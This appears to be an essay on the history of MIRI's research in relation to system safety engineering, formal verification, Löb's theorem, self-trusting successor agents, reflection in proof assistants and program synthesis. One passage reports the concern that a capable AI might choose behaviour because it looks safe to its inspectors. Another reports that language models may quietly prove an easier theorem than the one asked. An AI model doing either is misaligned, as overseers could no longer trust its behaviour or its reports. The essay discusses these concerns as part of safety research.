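In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, although both carried a collision warning system that researchers had analysed with formal methods. Schumann listed for Muehlhauser several problems that a proof about the software would not have covered. The pilots received conflicting instructions from the warning system and the air traffic controller. One airline had supposedly told its pilots to ignore warnings and fly the most profitable route, and the Swiss control centre was short of staff.

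Nancy Leveson, the best-known theorist of system safety engineering, defines the field as the management of hazards through analysis, design and management procedures. Engineers first list the hazards and trace how each could arise, then decide what the equipment, the operators and the organisation must do to prevent it. Weld and Etzioni cited Leveson's work in 1994 and asked how the safety of agents related to it, but left the question open.

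Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology complains that AI safety researchers have mostly overlooked this discipline. His *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had just published. He argues that AI researchers confuse safety with the reliability of a model, when only the whole system of software, people and institutions can be safe or unsafe. He acknowledges that the experts recommend system safety methods in the body of their report, but they left these methods out of the summary.

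The priorities of AI companies partly support his complaint. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Orr and colleagues (2025) name four sources of severe harm: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They concentrate on the first two. Leveson's methods apply most directly to mistakes and to risks that arise between organisations.

Even early researchers who used the term "safety engineering" meant something different from the established field. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), by Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, calls for machines with human-friendly values that they provably keep while improving themselves. This goal is close to MIRI's programme and has little to do with the established field's concerns, such as control rooms and staffing.

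MIRI answered this sort of criticism by arguing that hazard analysis usually treats a machine as something that breaks or confuses its operators. A very capable AI might also model the people who inspect it and choose behaviour because it looks safe to them. *Groundwork for AGI Safety Engineering* warns that researchers who rely on ordinary software design categories could overlook deception altogether.

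The reply is sound but incomplete. System safety engineers do study people as components with their own goals, including pilots who ignore alarms and managers who cut costs. But their methods were not designed for a component that searches for gaps in every safeguard and may be better at it than the engineers. A solution to machine deception, however, would not help a company that skipped its inspections to meet a deadline. MIRI had good reason to study the machine's goals, but that did not justify the wider field's neglect of the organisations that build and run it.

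### Guaranteed safe AI

In the 2020s several researchers returned to verification with more ambitious proposals, often grouped as "guaranteed safe AI". These combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a proof that the AI's actions will meet the specification if the model is right. The British government's research funding agency ARIA took up the idea in Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023). In August 2026 ARIA moved the work into a broader area called Trust Everything, Everywhere.

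The world model is the most ambitious part. Platzer's model covered a robot and some moving obstacles on a flat surface, while ARIA expects people to eventually build inspectable models of the physical and social conditions of human flourishing. Some advocates go further and want hardware that won't run any AI without a proof that the AI obeys the rules.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist and one of the most determined advocates of formal verification, argues that it is "not optional". He concludes from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a system has a safety property, there must be a formal proof of it. But the theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that follow from the chosen axioms, and those axioms may describe the world incompletely or wrongly. His stronger argument is that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident, so someone has to design the safety in.

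Critics object mainly to the promise of certainty. Proving that an AI will never help anyone make a biological weapon would require a complete model of cells, laboratories and human intentions as well as the software, and nobody has one. Engineers might still prove valuable things about narrower matters, such as which files and networks an AI can reach. The seL4 team proved roughly this about ordinary programs.

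Gordon's cycle of learning and checking also appears in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), which proposes agents that verify their model of the world while they are still learning it. When the margin of safety becomes too small, the verifier directs the agent to collect more data or refine the model. Gordon's engineers supplied a plan with a fixed set of states, whereas these agents would learn their models themselves. Building such an agent would extend her work.

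The vocabulary of verification has become part of mainstream AI safety. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) divides research on building trustworthy systems into specification and validation, design and implementation, and verification. Another part of its agenda covers monitoring and the resilience of society, which is closer to what Dobbe wants.

### Proofs written by AI

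AI has removed much of the labour that made seL4 exceptional. Klein's team needed years to write its 200,000 lines of proof, and AI systems now write machine-checked proofs that run to millions of lines. A proof assistant checks these proofs, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them, but someone still has to read the theorem and decide whether it is the right one to prove.

Language models can go wrong at this point. In January 2026 the software researcher Derek Jones warned a system safety mailing list, in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, that a model may replace a problem with an easier one and prove that instead. Every step can be valid even though the result doesn't answer the original question, much as with the program that reported 0 degrees. Users can prevent this by settling on the formal statement before the model starts. In mathematics that statement is often short enough for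 many experts to check, but a kernel's specification runs to thousands of lines, and Schumann expected errors to appear after five lines.

For ordinary software, specification is becoming the main obstacle. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt* (2015), Steinhardt said that computer scientists could verify only simple requirements, such as keeping a number within a range, and that he thought too few people were studying how to state complicated ones about the real world. Verifying AI systems that act in the world also requires an accurate model of their surroundings, which is just as hard to obtain as a specification, and making proofs easier to produce does not provide one. Engineers also have to connect the specification to a neural network whose workings they only partly understand.

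Proofs that take little effort to produce can still help expose a bad specification. Platzer's colleagues tested their models by trying to prove mundane facts that should follow from them. An engineer could do the same with the freezer program by asking for a proof that the reported temperature is one of those measured. The attempt would fail and reveal the missing requirement, but only if the engineer thought to check that property.

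## Logic and theorem proving: systems that trust their own proofs

Even with a perfect specification, a machine that relies on proofs and can replace itself has to decide whether to trust what its replacement will prove. MIRI made this its central technical problem in 2013, in a draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. The forum post that announced the draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes it as about 20,000 words long and aimed at mathematicians or "the highly mathematically literate". "Tiling" refers to machines that approve close copies of themselves, so that one pattern repeats like the tiles on a floor.

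### A machine that builds its successor

Imagine a machine that runs a cold store and must keep the temperature below −15 degrees. It acts only after it has proved, in a formal system S, that the action is safe. A formal system is a list of axioms together with rules for deriving theorems from them, and S includes ordinary arithmetic. The machine now designs a faster successor that will follow the same rule and use the same system. Switching on the successor is itself an action, so the machine first needs a proof that doing so is safe. It might reason like this:

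1. The successor will take an action only if S proves that the action is safe. The machine can establish this by reading the successor's code.
2. So for everything the successor does, S proves that it is safe.
3. So everything the successor does is safe.

The last step also needs the premise that if S proves an action safe, the action is safe. A person who trusts S would take this for granted. But the machine reasons only in S, so S would have to prove the premise, and by Löb's theorem S can do this only for actions it can already prove safe.

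The machine could do without the premise if it predicted everything its successor would do and proved each action safe separately, but then it would have little use for a successor. MIRI's researchers call the underlying idea the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. It holds that anyone who could predict a smarter agent's actions in detail would already be as smart as that agent. A machine therefore has to reason about its successor in general terms. In an abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares concede that real machines are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They studied proofs because they had no better formal model of this kind of general reasoning.

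### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb published his theorem in 1955, in answer to a question from Leon Henkin about statements that assert their own provability. Let S be a formal system whose axioms a computer can list and which includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Then for any statement A:

*If S proves "if S proves A, then A", then S proves A.*

The proof is short. Write □A for "S proves A" and → for "implies". It uses three facts about provability:

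- If S proves A, then S also proves □A, because S can check a finished proof.
- S proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B.
- S proves that □A implies □□A.

Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences also gives a sentence L that S proves is equivalent to "if S proves L, then A". Suppose S proves □A → A. All the reasoning that follows takes place inside S.

1. L implies (□L → A), by the way L was built. By the first two facts, □L therefore implies (□□L → □A).
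2. □L also implies □□L, by the third fact. So □L implies □A.
3. □A implies A, by the supposition. So □L implies A.
4. That is exactly what L asserts, so S proves L.
5. S therefore proves □L, and by step 3 it proves A.

If A is the false statement "0 = 1", then "if S proves A, then A" means that S does not prove 0 = 1, which is equivalent to S being consistent. A system that proves its own consistency therefore also proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, and Löb's theorem extends it from false statements to all statements.

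If engineers gave the cold store's machine a system that proved the missing premise for every action, the system would also prove every action safe, including switching off the cooling.

Engineers can safely add a weaker assumption. They can start with a sound system S₀ and form S₁ by adding the axiom that whatever S₀ proves is true. A machine that reasons in S₁ can use this axiom to approve a successor that reasons in S₀. S₂ adds the same kind of axiom about S₁, and S₃ adds one about S₂. But a machine that starts with S₃ can approve only three generations of successors this way, each reasoning in a weaker system than the last. A machine meant to improve itself would have to give up some of its reasoning power with every improvement.

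### What logicians already had

Logicians had studied such sequences of systems since the 1930s. In 1939 Alan Turing studied the effect of starting with a system such as Peano arithmetic and repeatedly adding a principle that expresses trust in the system built so far. The process can continue after all the finite steps by combining their results, so Turing numbered the steps with ordinals, which continue counting past infinity. In 1962 Solomon Feferman showed that suitable sequences prove every true statement of arithmetic. However, choosing a suitable sequence can require information that no computer program could supply.

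Turing and Feferman wanted to know how much mathematics people could prove by repeatedly accepting that their current system was trustworthy. MIRI's machine goes through the same sequence of systems in reverse, giving up one such assumption with each successor.

Researchers on proof assistants had encountered the problem in working software. In 1990 Robert Constable and three colleagues published a reflection rule for the proof assistant Nuprl. The rule lets a user conclude A from a proof that A is provable. To avoid contradictions, each use of the rule has a level and may rely only on uses at lower levels. Luke Muehlhauser later interviewed Constable for MIRI.

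Milawa, another theorem prover, comes closer to a machine that replaces itself. Users can swap its entire proof checker for a new one if they first prove that the old checker could also have proved everything the new one accepts. The new checker may be much faster, but it cannot prove any new theorems, so people who trusted the original have no reason to trust the replacement less. The required proof is only about which statements each checker accepts. It doesn't have to show that provable statements are true, so Löb's theorem does not prevent it.

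These researchers mostly wanted to make proofs shorter or faster. John Harrison surveyed reflection in 1995 and found no evidence that it had ever made an unworkable proof technique workable, though he conceded that it sometimes saved a good deal of time. A library for the proof assistant Coq that relies on reflection was later instrumental in the computer-checked proof of the four-colour theorem.

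The logician Raymond Smullyan had even put the problem in terms of belief, which he treated as a kind of provability, and asked what happens to logicians who reason about their own beliefs. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, credits Smullyan with this version of the problem but uses a form of MIRI's name for it, "Löb's Obstacle". He argues that the most popular logics of knowledge and belief ignore it. One of them, S5, has the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If the agent can also form the sentence L, with "knows" in place of "proves", Löb's argument shows that it knows every statement, including the false ones.

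Defenders of S5 can answer that their language contains no such sentences. Ahrenbach replies that people do reason about them, and that game theorists already use a self-referential definition of common knowledge. His second point is weak, since the usual logics of common knowledge have models and so are consistent. But he is right that a logic meant to describe human reasoners has to account for self-reference. Academic logicians had largely left this question out of their models of knowledge, although the theorem behind it was decades old.

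### What MIRI had read

MIRI clearly borrowed Löb's theorem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named their problem the "Löbian obstacle", and MIRI's researchers also used the theorem as a tool in their work on programs that cooperate. It is less clear how well they knew the related literature, and the best evidence comes from a mathematician outside the institute.

Nik Weaver of Washington University in St. Louis discussed the problem with participants in MIRI's December 2013 workshop and finished a paper on it that month. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver 2013) takes up a question from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Suppose a system proves that it can prove each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. Could someone design the system so that it always goes on to prove "A(n) holds for every n"?

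The answer is no. Let A(n) be the statement "n is not the code number of a proof that 0 = 1". If n is not the code number of such a proof, a finite calculation shows this, so the system can prove A(n). If n is the code number of such a proof, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). The system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that every A(n) is provable. If it could then conclude that every A(n) holds, it would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

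Weaver points out that this argument appears in Feferman's 1962 paper. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had therefore posed as open a question that specialists could have answered using work half a century old. They may never have read Feferman, or may have read him without seeing the connection. The mistake was easy to correct because a logician saw the draft within months and told them.

The theorem and the ladder of systems behind the successor problem had already been published. MIRI's researchers added a machine that acts on its proofs and has to justify handing over control. It is unclear from the 2013 work whether they rediscovered the ladder or took it from the logicians. By 2015 Fallenstein had co-written a paper that cited Gödel, Turing, Feferman, Nuprl, Milawa and Harrison, though her co-author, a specialist in theorem proving, may have supplied some of those references.

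### Attempts to get round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft contained two ways to build an endless line of successors whose reasoning never falls below a chosen strength. The forum article *Vingean Reflection* describes a flaw in one of them, known as Marcello's Waterfall after Herreshoff. The machine trusts its future self to achieve the goal, so it puts off the work. Its future self does the same, and the goal is never achieved. A modified version of the Waterfall avoids this "procrastination paradox", as does the other method, later called model polymorphism.

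Weaver called the two constructions "clever" but thought they had a nonstandard flavour, which he considered probably unavoidable. His own solution replaces truth with the looser idea of assertibility. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it, whether or not that justification is a formal proof in a particular system. His axioms allow a step from A to "A is assertible" but not the reverse. A system with these axioms can prove that all its theorems are assertible without conflicting with Löb's theorem, because it does not prove that they are all true.

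Weaver then changes the machine's rule for acting so that wherever it would accept A as grounds for an action, it also accepts "A is assertible". This lets a machine rely on an assistant that only proves theorems. In effect, the engineers who write the rule vouch for a step that the formal system can't justify. The problem is much harder if the successor can also act. Weaver then has to require κ layers of assertibility from the first machine and κ − 1 from the next, where κ is a number that the system never specifies. He described this solution as nonstandard too.

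Weaver also mentions in passing a cruder remedy, in which engineers let the successor think but not act, or forbid the machine to rewrite certain parts of its own code. A reader made a similar suggestion in 2024, in a comment on *seeking collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post that invited people to work on tiling agents. The reader accepted that the obstacle mattered for machines that improve themselves all the way to superintelligence, but said that researchers with a more modest aim might fix the top level of the design and let everything below it become very powerful. If that is good enough, the Löbian obstacle is a problem only for the first kind of machine, which is the hardest case and the one MIRI chose to study.

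### Probabilities in place of truth

MIRI's researchers had also tried to weaken the notion of truth, in the paper that Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Paul Christiano and Mihály Bárász began at the institute's first workshop and circulated in 2013. They started from the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem, from the 1930s, that no consistent system of this strength can define truth for its own statements, because it could then form the sentence "this sentence is not true".

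The four researchers gave every statement a probability and added a symbol P to the language to stand for those probabilities. They required the system to represent its own probabilities to any desired precision, though never exactly. If the probability of A lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the system must assign probability 1 to the statement that P(A) lies strictly between a and b.

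This condition avoids the paradox's contradiction. Let L be the sentence "P(L) is less than 1", and suppose that the probability of L is 0.8. The system is then certain that P(L) is below 0.9. That implies L, so the system must also be certain of L, which makes the probability of L 1 rather than 0.8. The same happens for any other value below 1, so the probability of L must be exactly 1. The system is then certain that P(L) is above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on. Because it is certain of L, it is also certain that P(L) is less than 1. This belief is false, but the error is smaller than any positive fraction, and no contradiction follows.

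The four proved that such an assignment of probabilities exists, using a fixed-point theorem that guarantees a solution without giving a way to calculate it. MIRI's later work on logical induction dealt with probabilities that a program could compute. The mathematician John Baez explained the probabilistic result on his blog in 2013. Weaver's work on assertibility made a similar trade, since both approaches must give up part of what "true" normally means for a system to express claims about its own statements. Neither result gave MIRI a working design for a machine that could approve its successor.

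### A logic inside itself

The clearest collaboration between MIRI and an academic field began with Ramana Kumar, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, who had his own reasons to study systems that verify themselves. In his thesis, *Self-compilation and self-verification*, submitted in May 2015, Kumar (2016) proposes self-verification as a benchmark for theorem provers. Engineers who prove software correct have to trust the program that checks their proofs, so an error in that program can undermine everything they build with it. The thesis is part of CakeML, a project to build a programming language with a fully verified compiler. In the acknowledgements, Kumar thanks his supervisors and collaborators on that project but nobody at MIRI.

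*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) moved the successor problem from paper into HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL). In higher-order logic, people can make general statements about functions and properties as well as about individual objects. Fallenstein and Kumar worked with two copies of the logic. HOL4 itself uses the "outer" copy, and the "inner" copy is a description of the same logic written inside the outer one.

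Kumar and three colleagues, building on earlier work by Harrison, had already proved in HOL4 that whatever the inner logic proves is true in every model of it. A model is a collection of sets that gives meaning to the logic's symbols. In a model, sets stand in for numbers, so Fallenstein and Kumar had to show that an inner-logic statement about those sets means the same thing as the outer logic's statement about the numbers themselves.

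They did this by building one particular model that mirrors the outer logic. A function sends each outer object to a set that represents it, and never sends two objects to the same set. An algorithm then works through a statement from its smallest parts upwards. For each part it produces a theorem that the inner version stands for the same thing as the outer one. Once it has reached the whole statement, the argument has three links:

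- the inner logic proves the statement;
- so the statement is true in the model;
- so the statement is true outside the model.

One example is the statement that 0 does not come directly after any whole number. The software produces a theorem that if the inner logic proves this statement, then the statement is true. It can produce such a theorem for almost any statement, even a false one. The automation took around 1,800 lines of code, supported by around 1,000 lines of proof script about the models.

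Gödel's theorem means that the outer logic has to assume something the inner logic does not. Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size larger than that of the set of whole numbers. Taking all the subsets of a smaller set never produces a set this large, and neither does joining together fewer than this many smaller sets. The usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, do not prove that such a size exists, but set theorists have long studied the assumption.

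This helps with successors, as in an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may install new versions of itself. If the part that checks and installs updates always stays the same, engineers need to justify trust in its proofs only once. But if an update may change that part too, each version has to trust the proofs that a later version will accept. Assuming one inaccessible cardinal is then not enough, because the inner logic cannot use that assumption again, and each further round of trust requires a larger inaccessible cardinal.

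Model polymorphism deals with this by leaving the number of rounds open. Before installing version v, the system requires a proof that, for every number t, if there are t levels of large cardinals, then v and its successors behave safely for t updates. Suppose the current version has t + 1 levels. It uses one to trust the proof about v, which leaves t levels, so v is safe for t updates. Counting the update to v itself, the current version is safe for t + 1 updates. Every version can therefore meet the same condition it sets for the next. Each generation still uses up one level, but nobody has to decide at the start how many generations there will be.

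The engineers have to assume that enough levels exist for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that a Mahlo cardinal, a much larger infinite size, would supply them. They implemented the basic reflection principle and model polymorphism in HOL4, but not the operating system, which only illustrated the method. They left a working self-modifying system for future work.

### What each side gained

CakeML's *Publications* lists the paper on pages 170 to 186 of the proceedings of Interactive Theorem Proving 2015, a conference in Kumar's field. The paper's acknowledgements name no funder. MIRI's *New paper* says that a grant from the Future of Life Institute funds the two authors' continued work, and the developers acknowledge support from the same programme in the notes to their code, *hol-reflection*.

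The project gave MIRI practical experience and showed that Fallenstein had been right to worry that people who studied only the mathematics would misjudge where the engineering difficulties lay. The most important unexpected difficulty came from polymorphism in HOL, which allows one definition to apply to many types of object, such as lists of numbers and lists of other things. The software had to treat each use of such a definition separately and keep the stand-ins for different types apart.

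Theorem-proving researchers gained automation for reflection and a firmer basis for earlier results. Kumar's previous proofs had relied on a list of set-theoretic assumptions written specifically for them. Fallenstein and Kumar showed that these assumptions follow from a standard one that set theorists already understood. Their joint paper extends earlier work from both fields and fully credits it.

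There is less sign that either field built on this work. MIRI next aimed to put toy agents inside HOL that reason using model polymorphism. CakeML's publication list includes many later papers by Kumar. One, published in 2022 and expanded in 2025, presents Candle, a verified version of the theorem prover HOL Light that continues the work on verified theorem provers in his thesis. Fallenstein appears on the list only once, and no later title mentions reflection or model polymorphism.

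Programming-language researchers have since returned to self-modification for reasons of their own. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, an invited paper at a leading logic conference, Amin (2026) proposes that a system should accept changes to itself only when they come with proofs. Language models could suggest both the changes and the proofs, and a small trusted checker would decide whether to accept them. In her demonstration, a programming language accepts a change that lets numbers act as multipliers, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while 1 + 2 still equals 3. The checker rejects another change that would double every numerical result, because nobody can prove that it preserves the language's existing behaviour.

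Amin also lets the checker's rules change, subject to another checker one level up. She lists the theory of repeated reflection among the open questions. Her references on such questions include Feferman's 1962 paper and Kumar's thesis, but no MIRI publications. The paper is only five pages long, so the omission is only weak evidence that she did not know them. Most of her sources come from research on self-inspecting programming languages that began in the early 1980s, before MIRI existed.

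## Programming languages and program synthesis

Amin's self-modifying language depends on a checker that rejects any change that lacks a proof. Many programming languages already include a weaker checker of this kind, which reads a program before it runs and rejects it if its parts are incompatible. MIRI discussed such tools with several of their leading designers in 2013 and 2014 but left them out of its research agenda. From 2017 it used some of them in work it mostly kept private.

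### What a type system rules out

A type describes the kind of value that part of a program handles, such as a number or a list. Suppose a hospital pump has a command that sets the dose in milligrams, and a nurse scans a label that gives the dose as 500 micrograms. The processor handles both as plain numbers, so a program that does not convert the units would pass 500 to the pump, and the patient would get 1,000 times the intended dose. A programmer can prevent this by declaring milligrams and micrograms as separate types. The compiler then rejects the program because the command requires one type and the program supplies the other. It will catch the same mistake anywhere else in the code, even if nobody thinks to test for it.

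The programmer now has to write a function that converts micrograms to milligrams. If she multiplies by 1,000 instead of dividing, the compiler will accept the function, because these types track only units.

Richer types can specify what a program must return. In *Robert Constable on correct-by-construction programming* (2014), Constable, who co-wrote Nuprl's reflection rule, described to Muehlhauser a type for programs that factor numbers. A program has this type only if, for every whole number above 1, it returns a list of prime powers whose product is that number. For 24,750 the answer is 2 × 3² × 5³ × 11. A program that passes this check cannot return a wrong factorisation, and Constable calls such programs "correct by construction".

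He expected the method to remain too expensive for wide use in industry for at least ten years. He also doubted that it suited machine learning algorithms, which people judge by how well they perform. But he thought machine learning would eventually guide proof assistants towards proofs that the assistants could then check.

### Flare and SAFE

MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, first approached this field as a newcomer, proposing a language to compete with existing ones. Its *Goals of Flare* (2001) announced a new programming language containing concepts "that have never been seen before". Flare was to represent both programs and data in XML, a standard text format in which anyone can add extra labels to an item without disturbing the rest. According to KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001), Yudkowsky wanted a language that would let an AI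 inspect and alter its own source code.

That aim was already about two decades old. The Singularity Institute acknowledged that dialects of Lisp, a much older language, already stored both programs and data as lists, and it presented Flare as an extension of that idea. Samantha Atkins, a programmer on the same mailing list as Yudkowsky, could scarcely imagine a "more crippled" basis for an advanced AI than a data-exchange format. Yudkowsky (2001) replied that the only alternatives were plain text and Lisp.

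By 2013 the institute was asking specialists about their work instead. Muehlhauser interviewed Greg Morrisett and then Benjamin Pierce about SAFE, a project to redesign a computer's hardware and software together to withstand attacks. Starting with the hardware made sense because, as Microsoft's *How low can safe languages go?* explains, most safe languages don't let programs manage memory or devices directly and so depend on code in unsafe languages to do it.

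SAFE's hardware attaches a tag to each piece of data and combines the tags at every instruction. If a program adds a secret number to a public one, for example, the system can tag the sum as secret and stop the program from publishing it. The hardware keeps a small store of rules for combining tags. When a rule is missing, software works it out from the current security policy.

Pierce's team had hoped to verify the operating system's running code, in the style of seL4. The code was too large and changed too fast, so they proved properties of simplified models and tested larger parts with random inputs. In *Benjamin Pierce on clean-slate security architectures* (2014), Muehlhauser reports that their most interesting proof so far showed that a program's secret inputs could not affect its public outputs on a simplified version of the hardware.

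Muehlhauser asked how much security this provided. Pierce guessed that if a well-engineered but unverified system scored 1 and a fully verified one scored 8, a finished SAFE would score about 4. He went no higher than 8 because every proof relies on assumptions. For example, an attacker with access to the processor could use a hair dryer to make the hardware misbehave.

Some of Muehlhauser's other contacts doubted that verification helped much, since many security holes come from dangers that nobody wrote into the requirements. Pierce answered that writing a specification forces someone to think about at least some of those dangers. His example was Unison, a program that keeps copies of files on two computers identical. Its specification required that every file be either fully updated or untouched when the program stopped. A user or a power cut could stop it at any moment, so the requirement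 had to hold at every moment. Pierce thought it would have been nearly impossible to go back and find all the places in the code that needed extra care.

He also polled friends in his field on whether engineers could make a complex system secure after building it. Most thought it basically impossible, although a few offered possible counterexamples, such as the web server Apache. Their answers supported MIRI's view that safety has to be part of a design from the start.

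### Programs that write programs

In program synthesis, the user supplies a requirement and the computer searches for a program that meets it. Suppose a user specifies that the list 3, 8 should return 8 and the list 2, 5, 6 should return 6. The synthesiser tries short programs first and discards any that fail an example. "Return the first number" fails, but "return the last number" passes both examples, so the search stops, although the user wanted the largest number. Adding a third example, in which 9, 4 should return 9, rules out that program, and the search can continue to "return the largest number".

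No finite set of examples fully determines which program is intended, since a program that stores the three example answers in a table would also pass. The only reason the synthesiser doesn't return that program is that it selects for short ones. A logical specification can cover every input, but someone has to write it correctly.

Paulo Tabuada of the University of California, Los Angeles, used program synthesis to control physical machines. Two colleagues had written rules by hand for two-legged robots. The robots walked well on flat ground but badly on uneven ground, and a small change to the rules could produce completely different behaviour. Tabuada told Muehlhauser in *Paulo Tabuada on program synthesis for cyber-physical systems* (2014) that his group first replaced the robot's continuous motion with a model that had a finite number of states. They then treated the task as a game between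 the program and the robot's surroundings, and a computer searched for a strategy that met the specification whatever the surroundings did. The group was applying the same techniques to cruise control and lane-keeping with Toyota and Ford.

Tabuada thought synthesis was more likely than verification to cope with large systems, because a synthesiser can keep to designs it can guarantee, while a verifier has to deal with whatever design the engineers chose. Keeping to those designs may rule out better solutions. For example, a synthesised car controller might be able to act when a delay passes a fixed limit, but not when the average of several delays does. He expected researchers to soon find techniques that would guarantee the safety of highly autonomous systems. But he assumed that engineers would supply the specification, and nobody knew how to write one for a machine with broad responsibilities.

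### The January 2014 conversation

Muehlhauser had discussed that difficulty with Jacob Steinhardt three months before the interview with Tabuada appeared. Their published notes paraphrase what each said (Steinhardt and Muehlhauser, 2014).

Muehlhauser blamed MIRI's trouble reaching academics on "inferential distance", the number of unfamiliar steps between what listeners already believe and the conclusion. Steinhardt thought that differences in culture and communication might be a bigger problem. He would have argued for safety research on ordinary engineering grounds: people increasingly rely on autonomous systems, and badly engineered ones cause harm, so researchers need ways to prevent unacceptable software errors.

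Muehlhauser had once drafted an article along these lines, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs". Some people disliked the idea because they feared it would attract researchers to work of almost no value. Muehlhauser thought it might steer them towards program synthesis and program analysis, which examines code for errors or useful properties. He considered both valuable and said synthesis might be even more likely to be useful than MIRI's work on decision theory, though he was not sure. Steinhardt shared that intuition.

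Steinhardt then said that program analysts were fairly good at proving that a program met formal requirements, but that it was much harder to find requirements that matched what people intuitively wanted. He would raise the same problem with Open Philanthropy in 2015. Few people worked on it, he said, because nobody saw a promising approach. He knew of little writing on the subject, but pointed Muehlhauser to Daikon, a tool that observes a program as it runs and proposes properties that seem always to hold. He thought more people would work on the problem if there were a good way to measure progress, since researchers tend to choose problems where they can evaluate their results.

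Steinhardt and Muehlhauser differed over where to start. Steinhardt wanted to begin with present-day systems and work up to harder ones, although he conceded that methods that worked on the easier systems might not help with the harder ones. Muehlhauser thought this would often happen. Engineers can test a self-driving car, switch it off, adjust it and test it again, but he did not think they could do this with a machine that was improving itself. He was still fairly optimistic that synthesis could scale up. He suggested that in a couple of decades the verified core MIRI hoped for might be a few orders of magnitude larger than seL4, and that a computer might even synthesise it. Engineers would still have to decide what values to give the machine.

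They also disagreed about forecasts. Muehlhauser complained that AI researchers would tell him human-level AI was 300 years away and then admit they had never studied the question. Steinhardt found their attitude reasonable. A forecast might affect which field someone entered, he said, but after that a researcher should work on the next fundamental difficulty, whether AI was 20 years away or 100. He advised MIRI to show academics such a difficulty instead of asking them to accept its whole view of the future. He thought long-term safety was very important, but MIRI's website had put him off because it displayed claims he rejected. He also thought Yudkowsky often wrote unclearly and tried too hard to win converts.

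When asked where he would send talented researchers, Steinhardt put the specification problem first. He also suggested research on values, verification methods that could handle probabilities, and better tools for understanding what AI systems had learned. He did not think decision theory was likely to be relevant, so he could not advise Muehlhauser on how to persuade others that it was.

### Why the agenda did not follow

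Muehlhauser later interviewed Constable, Tabuada and Pierce between March and May 2014, so he took the subject seriously. But the agenda MIRI announced that December gave program synthesis no major place. Soares and Fallenstein left out verification because a capable community was already working on it, and that reason applies equally well to synthesis. Muehlhauser had told Steinhardt that program analysis and synthesis already received far more investment than MIRI's own kind of research.

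That reason does not apply to the problem Steinhardt considered hardest, because he had said that few people were working on it. Part of that problem did enter the agenda, as the question of how to state beneficial goals formally. But MIRI asked it about machines far more capable than people, whereas Steinhardt wanted to begin with far less capable ones. MIRI also made little progress on the question. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), it rated its progress on specifying values at 1 out of 5 for 2015 and 2 for 2016, compared with 5 in both years for its research on logical uncertainty and related questions.

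Disagreement within MIRI probably also mattered. Muehlhauser told Steinhardt that the engineering story could draw people to subjects Muehlhauser found plausible, such as synthesis, but might not draw them to the work Yudkowsky thought useful. Muehlhauser was the director, but Soares and Fallenstein wrote the agenda. No public document records how they weighed his view of synthesis, so how much this disagreement mattered is a guess.

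Other safety researchers did come from the field. Rohin Shah started a doctorate in program synthesis at Berkeley and joined the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that safety was important. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*, he then studied how people could specify good behaviour without much effort and without writing a reward function, a formula that scores what a machine does. This is close to the problem that Steinhardt had recommended.

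MIRI also took part in a small public collaboration with Jason Gross, a programming-language researcher. At MIRI's June 2015 workshop on decision theory, Fallenstein helped Gross start a computer-checked version of Löb's theorem, as Gross notes alongside the code. *Löb's theorem* (Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein, 2016) developed the work in Agda, a programming language and proof assistant, and was submitted to a leading conference on functional programming.

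The argument relies on a known correspondence in which each statement is a type and each proof is a program of that type. The premise "if S proves A, then A" then becomes an interpreter, a program that takes the code of any program of type A and runs it to produce a value of type A. If a language had such an interpreter for every type, Löb's theorem would supply a value of every type, including the empty type, which by definition has none. So if the theorem applies to a language in which every program finishes, that language cannot contain a full interpreter for itself. MIRI had met the same obstacle in its work on machines that trust their successors.

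### Haskell behind closed doors

In April 2017 MIRI announced that it would explore new directions without publishing the work until at least late that year, partly because the results might speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. It was also looking for software engineers to build and test its ideas. Its trials for engineers that summer led to one hire, according to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018).

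*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) gives the fullest public description of the new research, which mainly sought new foundations for optimisation, the process by which a machine searches for good solutions. Modern AI systems learn mostly by gradient descent, which adjusts millions of numbers in small steps and produces a system that people struggle to understand. MIRI wanted a method as widely applicable as gradient descent, but transparent from the beginning. Soares did not expect the method to compete on speed, or to classify pictures of cats any time soon.

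The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a functional language, in which programmers build programs mainly by combining functions. They often used type theory to reason about that code. Soares told prospective recruits that they would get clear feedback from questions such as "did my code type-check?" He wanted very strong programmers and did not require a doctorate or machine learning experience.

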